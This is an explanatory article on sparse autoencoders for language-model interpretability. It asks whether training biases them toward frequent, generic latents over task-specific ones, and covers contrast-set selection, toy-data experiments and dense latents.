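# Do sparse autoencoders find task-specific features of language models, or common generic ones?

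## Sparse autoencoders, activation frequency and contrast sets

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a language model to break each state into a few parts that a person can understand. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to look for the parts that a model relies on for a task, such as arithmetic or step-by-step reasoning. Usually they compare text that involves the task with text that does not. They often find parts with no obvious connection to the task, such as one for the word "wait" or one that is active on all sorts of text. Researchers disagree about whether this is because of the SAE, the language model or the comparison.

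### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The vector is a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. It has 4,096 entries in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the model that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study in *Beyond Token Scale*.

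In layers where the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry of an activation separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read an activation one entry at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. Suppose a model represents each feature, meaning some property of the text, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though any two of them would interfere somewhat when present together. The paper calls this superposition.

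Storing more features than there are dimensions causes little interference only if the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network that had five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues are unsure how much of this carries over to real models. But if something similar happens in a language model, rare features are the ones that make its neurons hard to interpret, and a sparse autoencoder that recovered only common features would miss much of what it was built to find.

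### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder learns to copy its input through a middle layer much smaller than the input, which forces it to compress. An SAE's middle layer can be much larger than the input, but only a few of its units may be nonzero at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) motivate this design in *Position* by noting that all the text on the internet may span a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence contains very few.

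The units of the middle layer are latents. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent responds to an activation **x**, and the second half, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions to rebuild **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here M is the number of latents, **w**ᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder weights and the offset of latent i, **d**ᵢ is its direction in the decoder, and **c** is a constant offset. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The full set of directions **d**ᵢ is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

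$$\text{loss} = \big\langle R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x}) \big\rangle, \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over the activations in the training data, normally one per token. R is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. S is the sparsity penalty, to which each active latent adds an amount proportional to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the f's and stretching the **d**'s.

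The two terms conflict because, for a given number of latents, a more faithful copy generally needs more of them active. The average number of latents active on a token is called L0. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three had an L0 below 300, and their copies accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

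Later designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, compare four:

- ReLU SAEs keep every positive value and rely on a penalty like the one above, which also shrinks the values that survive.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.
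- JumpReLU SAEs keep a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

With BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens that used a single latent and others that used more than 80.

Many papers call latents "features", which obscures the question of whether the latents an SAE learns match the features the language model represents. The SAE's training loss doesn't guarantee that they do.

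### How often a latent is active

The activation frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active, meaning fᵢ(**x**) is above zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Jumping Ahead* by running 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the language model and the SAE and counting the tokens on which each latent was active.

An SAE's design determines how often its latents activate on average. If k of its M latents are active on a typical token, the average frequency is k/M. For k = 32 and M = 4,096 that is about 0.8%, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) measures the same figure on a speech model. Wang and colleagues allow 128 active latents out of 65,536, an average of about 0.2%.

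Few latents are active at close to the average frequency, though. A small number are active very often, and a great many are rarely active. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) orders latents from most to least frequent and fits a Zipf curve, on which frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, as it does for words in a language. The fit is close (R² of 0.982, where 1 is perfect), and closer still for ranks 100 to 20,000.

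The dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are at the top of the ranking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in dictionaries of about 131,000, or fewer than 80 per dictionary. But in an SAE of the size that Wang and colleagues use, one latent active on half of all tokens takes up as much of the sparsity budget as 256 latents of average frequency.

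Dead latents, at the other end of the frequency range, are never active on a sample of some ten million tokens. They made up 65% of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports only 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary trained on GPT-4 with techniques to prevent dead latents.

The shape of the tail depends on the training method as well as on the language model. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of SAE, all with an L0 of 32. The median latent was active on 0.24%, 0.43% or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type, and the type with the lowest median also had the most latents active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent's frequency therefore may not reflect the frequency of anything in the language model.

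How common a latent appears also depends on whether its activations are counted by token or by document. A latent that is active on 0.2% of tokens would occur at least once in about 86% of 1,000-token documents if its activations were independent across tokens. Real activations cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a latent that is active on few tokens can easily occur in a large share of documents.

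### Picking latents with a contrast set

Even a small dictionary has thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand for each new question. Researchers therefore use a contrast set, which consists of two bodies of text, one that involves the task and one that doesn't.

Suppose someone wants to find the latents that a model uses for arithmetic. She collects a few hundred prompts such as "47 + 38 =" and a few hundred passages from news articles, runs both sets through the language model, and passes the activations through the SAE. For each latent, she reduces the values over each text to one number, such as the mean or maximum over tokens. She then gives each latent a selection score that increases with the gap between its values on the two sets, ranks all the latents by that score, and examines the highest-scoring ones.

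Published studies rank latents by comparing sets of text, but they use different sets and measures. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* keeps the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the percentage difference between a target dataset and another dataset. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) averages the differences from two comparison pools, so that a latent has to stand out from both to rank high. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text with non-reasoning text and kept the top 100 latents, ranked by the difference in means relative to the spread.

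The arithmetic prompts call for addition, unlike the news passages, but they are also far shorter and contain more digits, plus signs and equals signs, and hardly any names or verbs. A latent that responds to any of these other differences will score well, whether or not the model uses it to add.

### Two claims that need separating

The conclusion that "SAEs find generic features" conflates two different claims. People tend to draw it when the list is full of common, uninformative latents.

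The learning claim is that the dictionary lacks latents for rare, task-specific features. Some evidence for this claim does not depend on a contrast set. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. More generally, whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often the concept occurred in the training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the claim on artificial data, where the true features are known. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features.

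The selection claim is that the dictionary contains the task-specific latents, but the ranking puts common ones above them. For example, a latent for carrying a digit in a sum might be active on 30% of the arithmetic prompts and none of the news passages, while a latent for digits is active on all of the prompts and 40% of the passages. If the score is the difference between the two percentages, the digit latent gets 60 points and the carrying latent gets 30, although only the carrying latent is specific to arithmetic. If a hundred latents for symbols and layout also score above 30, the carrying latent drops off the list.

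Either claim can be true while the other is false. In the example just given, the dictionary is fine but the ranking hides what it contains. But a researcher might choose her texts perfectly, comparing sums that need carrying with otherwise identical sums that do not, and still find nothing because the SAE has no latent for carrying. Both faults can also occur together. A better score or better texts can fix only a fault of selection, while fixing a fault of learning requires a different SAE.

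When a ranking finds only generic latents, the autoencoder may have no task-specific ones, or the ranking may have missed them. Ma and colleagues inserted a few words into non-reasoning text, choosing for each candidate latent the words that most strongly activated it. Depending on the configuration, this activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, which is a serious problem for calling them "reasoning features". But the test covered only the top-ranked latents, so it doesn't show whether a better candidate ranked lower or didn't exist. The borough count has a milder version of this problem, since Templeton and colleagues looked only at the five most active latents on the last token of each prompt and would have counted a borough latent in sixth place as missing.

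Information can also be present without a latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### What "generic" can mean

The word "generic" covers at least three kinds of latent in this debate, and evidence about one kind says little about the others.

A generic feature can mean a dense latent, which is active on a large share of tokens or nearly all of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) describe dense latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence. They also describe one, active on 16% of tokens, that raises or lowers the model's preference for words beginning with R.

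It can also mean a latent for a common word or phrase. The standard example is "wait", which in reasoning text often marks the point where a model backtracks on a step. Wang and colleagues note that "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking, while a sentence about a blocked route and a second attempt describes backtracking without the word. "Wait" is a lexical cue, a word that tends to accompany backtracking. A latent for "wait" need not be dense, since the word makes up a small share of ordinary text.

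The share of such latents in a dictionary is uncertain. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from a BatchTopK SAE and tested whether the texts that strongly activated each one shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. A latent could fail either because a surface rule explained its activations or because it had no recognisable pattern, so the other 83% are not necessarily all word detectors.

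Finally, "generic" can mean a latent that many tasks use. Such a latent may be rare in general text and have a definite meaning. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on errors in Python, C and Scheme code, such as misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs. It was not active on typos in English prose. When they set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. Debugging, code review and predicting a program's output might all use this latent, so it is generic in this sense but still informative.

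Researchers give three main explanations for why common latents rank highest. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) attribute it to training. They argue that an SAE with a fixed number of latents and a broad range of training text uses them for patterns that occur everywhere, since those most reduce the average loss over tokens, and has too few left for any one domain. Sun and colleagues defend the common latents, arguing that many carry signals the language model needs nearly all the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to the comparison, because text that involves a task also differs in wording and style from the text it is compared with, and a latent can rank highly on that difference alone.

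## The case that training favours frequent features

The first of these explanations is that the training loss favours frequent features. If training assigns latents to the features that lower the SAE's average loss the most, most features tied to one task will not get one, because they are rare in general text.

### What a latent saves

Consider one feature that overlaps with no other. It is present on a fraction p of tokens, and there it adds a vector of length a to the activation, in a direction **d** of length 1. If the SAE has a latent for that direction and gives it the value f, the loss on such a token is

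$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The best value is f = a − λ/2, as long as a is greater than λ/2. (For anything weaker the best value is zero, and the latent is useless.) The loss is then λa − λ²/4. Without the latent, the SAE copies nothing and the loss is a². Having the latent therefore saves

$$a^2 - \left(\lambda a - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

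each time the feature occurs. Over all tokens the average saving is p⟨(a − λ/2)²⟩, where the average in brackets covers only the tokens on which the feature is present.

If λ is 0.2, a feature that occurs on one token in 10 with strength 1 reduces the SAE's average loss by 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081. A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 with strength 5 reduces it by 0.0001 × 4.9², or 0.0024. The common feature therefore reduces the loss 34 times as much, although it is only one-fifth as strong. The rare feature would need a strength of about 28.6 to match it. The formula does not depend on what a feature means or whether the language model needs it.

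TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty λ, so a latent reduces the squared reconstruction error by a² whenever its activation is among those the SAE keeps. The average reduction is still proportional to p.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, extend this reasoning to a whole dictionary. In their simplest case, the features are at right angles, all have strength 1, and each gets one latent or none. Each latent then reduces the loss by p(1 − λ), slightly less than in the derivation above because they assume it reconstructs its feature perfectly. The best dictionary of N latents therefore represents the N most frequent features, and a larger one adds the next most frequent. If frequency falls as a power of rank, the loss falls as a power of N, as it does in practice when people train larger SAEs.

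Common features may also take more than one latent each. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, rather than lying along a single direction. Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE trained on points from a circle could keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with dozens of latents, each for a short arc. If such a feature is common, adding another latent for it can lower the loss more than adding one for a rare feature. In one simulation where only the most frequent feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Whether this happens in language models is an open question. When Michaud and colleagues also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding latents early.

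In the derivation, p is the feature's frequency in the SAE's own training data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby therefore propose training SAEs on a narrower range of text, which makes a domain's features more common there.

### When latents are not scarce

How much a feature would lower the loss determines whether it gets a latent only if there are too few latents. If some are spare, using one for any feature that lowers the loss is an improvement, and SAEs often have spare latents. About two-thirds of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, so it had room for rare features that would have lowered the loss a little.

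The derivation describes the best possible dictionary but not how training reaches it, which may explain the gap. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that for an isolated feature, the average correction to the latent's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. For a given error in direction, a latent improves ten times more slowly if its feature is ten times rarer. They prove a version of this for a whole dictionary, assuming the latents' values stay fixed while the directions adjust. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest part's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the most common latent's frequency to the rarest's. Many SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, which reduces this disparity but doesn't eliminate it. In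 an idealised case where frequencies follow a Zipf curve, the minimum ratio of learning times falls to roughly its square root.

A different learning rule can divide out the effect of a feature's frequency on how fast it is learned. Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE, BeFOND, on such a rule, and on synthetic data it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the other SAEs they tested. BeFOND also computes its latents' values in repeated steps instead of one pass through an encoder, which may explain part of the improvement.

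SAEs show some sign of slow learning on real models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and matched their latents one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the reference at 5 million, so the loss settles long before the dictionary does, as one would expect if latents for rare features formed last. But we can't tell from an overall match rate which latents formed late. SAEs with different random starting points also learn substantially different latents from the same data, so some of the mismatch would probably remain however long training continued.

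### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check directly which ones an SAE has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each activation is a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of an average of 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. Features switch on independently, with strengths that vary around 1. Their frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about once in 316,000 samples for the rarest to about once in 16 for the most common.

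Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on these data: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to rebuild the activation by itself. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values in the data. To measure recovery, the researchers found the latent closest in direction to each true feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

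All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka's recovered features shifted slightly towards the middle of the frequency range, and it missed some of the most common features as a result.

Simple arithmetic shows how an SAE can score so well with so few features. The frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent 9% of features occupy the top 0.387 of a power. Their share of all activations is

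$$\frac{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-1.587}}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}} \approx 0.59$$

The most frequent features, fewer than one in ten, supply 59% of the activations and about the same share of the variance, since all features have the same distribution of strengths. The rest of the variance the SAEs explained presumably came from latents that blend several features. By the same calculation, the most frequent 43% of features supply almost 99% of the activations. Yet TopK explained no more variance than the others did, so on these data explained variance barely distinguishes an SAE that has found 43% of the features from one that has found 8%.

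Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective biases SAEs towards the most frequent features. Their result fits that conclusion, but it doesn't fit the idea that common features take up latents that rare ones need, because the SAEs had enough latents for every feature. A better candidate explanation is that SAEs learn rare features slowly.

A second experiment suggests that unequal frequencies are not the whole problem. Every feature had the same frequency, 0.625%, which again gives 20 active features per sample. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three methods recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal frequencies, each of those three methods had found more than 200.

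The two experiments would be consistent if each type of SAE learned only features above some minimum frequency. In the first experiment, the most frequent 9% of features each appeared in more than about 2.6% of samples, and the most frequent 43% in more than about 0.09%. The features in the second experiment all had a frequency of 0.625%, which lies between the two. If the minimum is near 0.09% for TopK and near 2.6% for the others, TopK should find every feature in the second experiment and the others none, which is close to what happened. Two conditions are too few to establish this, but repeating the second experiment at other frequencies would test it. Even if it is right, frequency can't explain why the minimum differs thirtyfold between designs trained on the same data, so it isn't the only cause of failure.

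Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of k active latents per sample, which leaves training fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the activations. These alternatives exist because features overlap, and the derivation for an isolated feature also ignored this overlap.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares trained SAEs with one built by hand from the true features of a toy dataset. When L0 was lower than the number of features present, the trained SAEs reconstructed the data more accurately than the hand-built one, even though their latents were mixtures that barely resembled the true features. L0 was not too low in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison shows that an SAE can reduce its loss by moving away from the true features, regardless of how frequent those features are.

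*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more general reason. An SAE receives the features already added together, so its loss rewards reconstructing their sum. This differs from a loss that would reward recovering the individual features, and the gap depends on how much the features' directions overlap. The language model fixes those directions, so the SAE can't reduce the overlap. The gap disappears when the features are extremely sparse. Rarity makes an activation easier to separate into features, because fewer are present at once, but it also gives the SAE fewer examples of each rare feature to learn from.

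### How common a concept has to be

Evidence from a real model goes back to 2024, when Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had a latent in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides the London boroughs, they tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with single-word names that had little ambiguity, and estimated how common each concept was by counting its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

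A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. The smallest dictionary had about 1 million live latents, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in a million tokens. The other two had about 2.7 million and 12 million, and their thresholds were proportionally lower. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They inferred that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The four categories of concept had similar thresholds, so the pattern is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one category, such as chemical elements.

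The counts are rough because, for example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. A more serious problem is that the SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. Claude may have no distinct feature for some of the missing concepts, in which case there was nothing for the SAEs to find. The London boroughs are better evidence on this point because Claude could list them all, though it could do that without a separate feature for each.

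If the thresholds are right, they also limit how much this argument can explain. Backtracking in a chain of reasoning, or carrying a digit in a sum, surely occurs more than once in 12 million tokens of ordinary text, so a dictionary as large as Templeton and colleagues' should have room for both. But many studies use dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. If the same rule held for those, a concept would have to appear about once in 16,000 tokens, and plenty of task-specific features could be rarer than that. However, the smallest dictionary in the analysis had a million latents, so the rule may not hold for much smaller ones.

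### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can also favour specific latents over general ones. Suppose a model has one feature for "dog" and another for "golden retriever", at right angles and each of strength 1. Every golden retriever is a dog, so both features are present whenever the text mentions a golden retriever. With λ at 0.2 and a separate latent for each feature, the loss on that token is 2 × 0.19, or 0.38. The combined vector has length √2, so a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would reduce the loss to 0.2 × √2 − 0.01, or about 0.27.

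The SAE therefore does better if its golden-retriever latent also carries the meaning "dog" and the dog latent stays off. Researchers call it feature absorption when a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. The general latent then means roughly "dog, unless it's a golden retriever". Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, because using one latent instead of two frees one of the k places for another latent.

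Absorption increases how much a specific latent lowers the training loss. If the SAE already has a dog latent, adding an ordinary golden-retriever latent lowers the loss by 0.81 each time the breed comes up, and adding one that absorbs "dog" lowers it by about 0.92. Absorption also means that the general latent is sometimes inactive when the general feature is present. In a contrast set about dogs, the dog latent would score lower for every breed whose latent had absorbed it, and some of the breed latents might rank high instead. Absorption therefore works against the tendency to find only generic latents, but its effect is weaker than that of frequency, because it increases the reduction per mention by 13%, while the number of mentions can differ between features by a factor of thousands.

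More training data doesn't seem to remove absorption. Ghosh and colleagues measured how far other latents had taken over part of the role of a concept's main latent, and SAEs trained on a small fraction of the data often scored better than the 500-million-token reference. This makes sense if absorption lowers the loss, since we then wouldn't expect longer training to undo it. More training should, however, help with rare features that are just slow to learn.

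### How far toy data can speak for real models

The clearest evidence that SAEs prefer frequent features comes from artificial data. Researchers usually defend such data as a best case for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where features may not be single directions. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect more realistic data to be harder than theirs, in which features are independent of each other.

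That inference holds only if the artificial data are easier in every respect, and Korznikov and colleagues' data are probably harder in one. With their 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between nearest neighbours is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much as SynthSAEBench's do in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If they are right, Korznikov and colleagues' features are far more crowded than those of a real model.

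SynthSAEBench is more realistic in other ways too. Its features are correlated, and about two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only together with its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. In their tests, the best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88 out of 1 on how well each latent detected its closest true feature. Part of the shortfall comes from hedging, *SynthSAEBench*'s term for blending features, particularly those that tend to occur together. An SAE with too few latents can lower its loss this way, as well as by keeping the most common features and dropping the rest, as in Michaud and colleagues' simple case.

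Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types of SAE on this dataset, and TopK again did best. With k at 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Matryoshka came last, although it had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests. Korznikov and colleagues average their score over all the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents instead, so an SAE with accurate latents can score well in their tests even if it misses most of the features.

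*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features of SynthSAEBench, and counts the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. This is a reasonable approximation when frequency varies widely and strength hardly varies, as in SynthSAEBench, where average strength only falls from 5 to 4 between the most common features and the rarest. If the rare features of a real model were much stronger than its common ones, the order of preference could change, because the saving from learning a feature depends on the square of its strength. No one knows how strong a real model's features are, how many there are or how they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several of these unknowns among the limits of their method, and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

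One toy result has already failed to carry over to a real language model. TopK was far better than the other three designs at finding Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features, but it had no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where they compared trained SAEs with versions whose parts they had fixed at random. They now call TopK's success an artefact of the simplified setup, so the other three designs' failure might be partly an artefact too.

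Templeton and colleagues' threshold can be roughly applied to Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests. For a dictionary of 3,200 live latents, it would be about one sample in 3,200. In the tests, 54% of features are more common than that, so the rule predicts that an SAE would find about 54% of them. TopK came fairly close, with 43%, but the other three SAEs found less than a fifth as many as predicted. The comparison is loose, since it treats a sample as a token and a word count as a feature's frequency. Templeton and colleagues also used a ReLU SAE, which the artificial tests didn't include. Still, both studies find that SAEs tend to miss rare features, and the losses on Claude 3 Sonnet look much smaller than the 7–9% recovery rate suggests.

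## The case that frequent latents reflect real model computation

Latents for frequent features may describe something the language model computes, even if training favours those features. Sun and colleagues argue this for dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that dense latents were a by-product of training, and some had changed the training loss to remove them. If Sun and colleagues are right, an SAE without dense latents could leave out part of what the model does.

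### Opposed pairs

Most of their evidence comes from Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with about 16,000 latents each, they found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions.

This makes sense for a signal that is always present, such as how far a token is into its paragraph. The signal varies along a line, above and below its average, but a latent's value can't be negative. The SAE therefore needs one latent for each half of the line. To measure the pattern, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

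$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

where **w** stands for a latent's encoder weights and **d** for its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 when some other latent is nearly opposite in both. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs and on GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. Since each pair rebuilds a single direction, a dictionary with 100 dense latents may represent only about 50 dense signals.

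### Removing the dense directions

Training might produce such pairs regardless of what the activations contain. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the vectors that combinations of their directions can produce. They set that part of every activation to zero and trained a new SAE on the remainder. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the experiment with a dictionary twice as large.

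The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original and comparison SAEs. Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations, at least in the one layer that Sun and colleagues tested. The number of dense latents levelled off early in training, and longer training didn't remove them.

But this doesn't show that each dense latent matches a dense feature. A dense latent might blend many rarer features that partly share a direction. Removing that direction would remove the blend too, so the experiment would give the same result. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such blends, and say that telling them apart from true dense features is an open problem.

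An SAE can also rebuild activations fairly well without dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, pointed out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so that the penalty becomes proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

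where pᵢ is the frequency of latent i and p₀ sets how common a latent must be before the extra term matters. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens costs 3, while 100 latents each active on 0.5%, which would cost the same under a plain L0 penalty, together cost about 0.53. On a chat version of Gemma-2-9B, this penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents, and reconstruction at a given L0 became only slightly worse.

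This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, because the directions are still in the activations and the new SAE still has to reconstruct them. Smith and colleagues note that the penalty may split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and they are unsure whether to remove frequent latents at all. But their result means that the number of frequent latents depends on the SAE's training loss as well as on the language model.

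How often latents are active also depends on the sparsity setting. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, and allowed up to 512 latents to be active at once. In their smallest dictionary, which had 2,048 latents, the average latent was active on 25% of tokens at that limit, so dense latents were unavoidable. At that setting, single latents became worse at predicting labels in a set of 61 classification tasks, and removing a latent affected a wider range of the model's outputs. Current SAEs usually have a much lower L0, so their few dense latents need another explanation.

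### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues offer such explanations for six classes of dense latent:

| Class | What it tracks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | A latent in layer 5 is active at the start of paragraphs and ignores line breaks added artificially |
| Context binding | Which of a text's topics is current | A pair in layer 12 separates casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another |
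| Entropy regulation | How uncertain the model is about the next token | The combined activation of a pair in layer 25 correlates strongly with that uncertainty |
| First letters | The initial letter of possible next tokens | For a latent active on 15% of tokens, 97 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with M |
| Part of speech | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | One latent in layer 2 is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and its opposite on function words and proper nouns |
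| First principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | One opposed pair rebuilds most of this direction |

The evidence that the model uses these signals is stronger for entropy regulation and context binding than for position and part of speech. For position and part of speech, the evidence is a correlation between the latent and a property of the text, while for the other two classes Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model.

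Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some directions in the last layer have almost no direct effect on which token comes next, but they can still affect entropy because the model rescales each activation to a standard size before predicting. A large component in one of these directions shrinks everything else, which makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of latents aligned with these directions, entropy fell, as expected. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, which suggests that the pair acts through the rescaling. Other latents aligned with the same directions had little effect on entropy, so alignment alone doesn't establish what a latent does.

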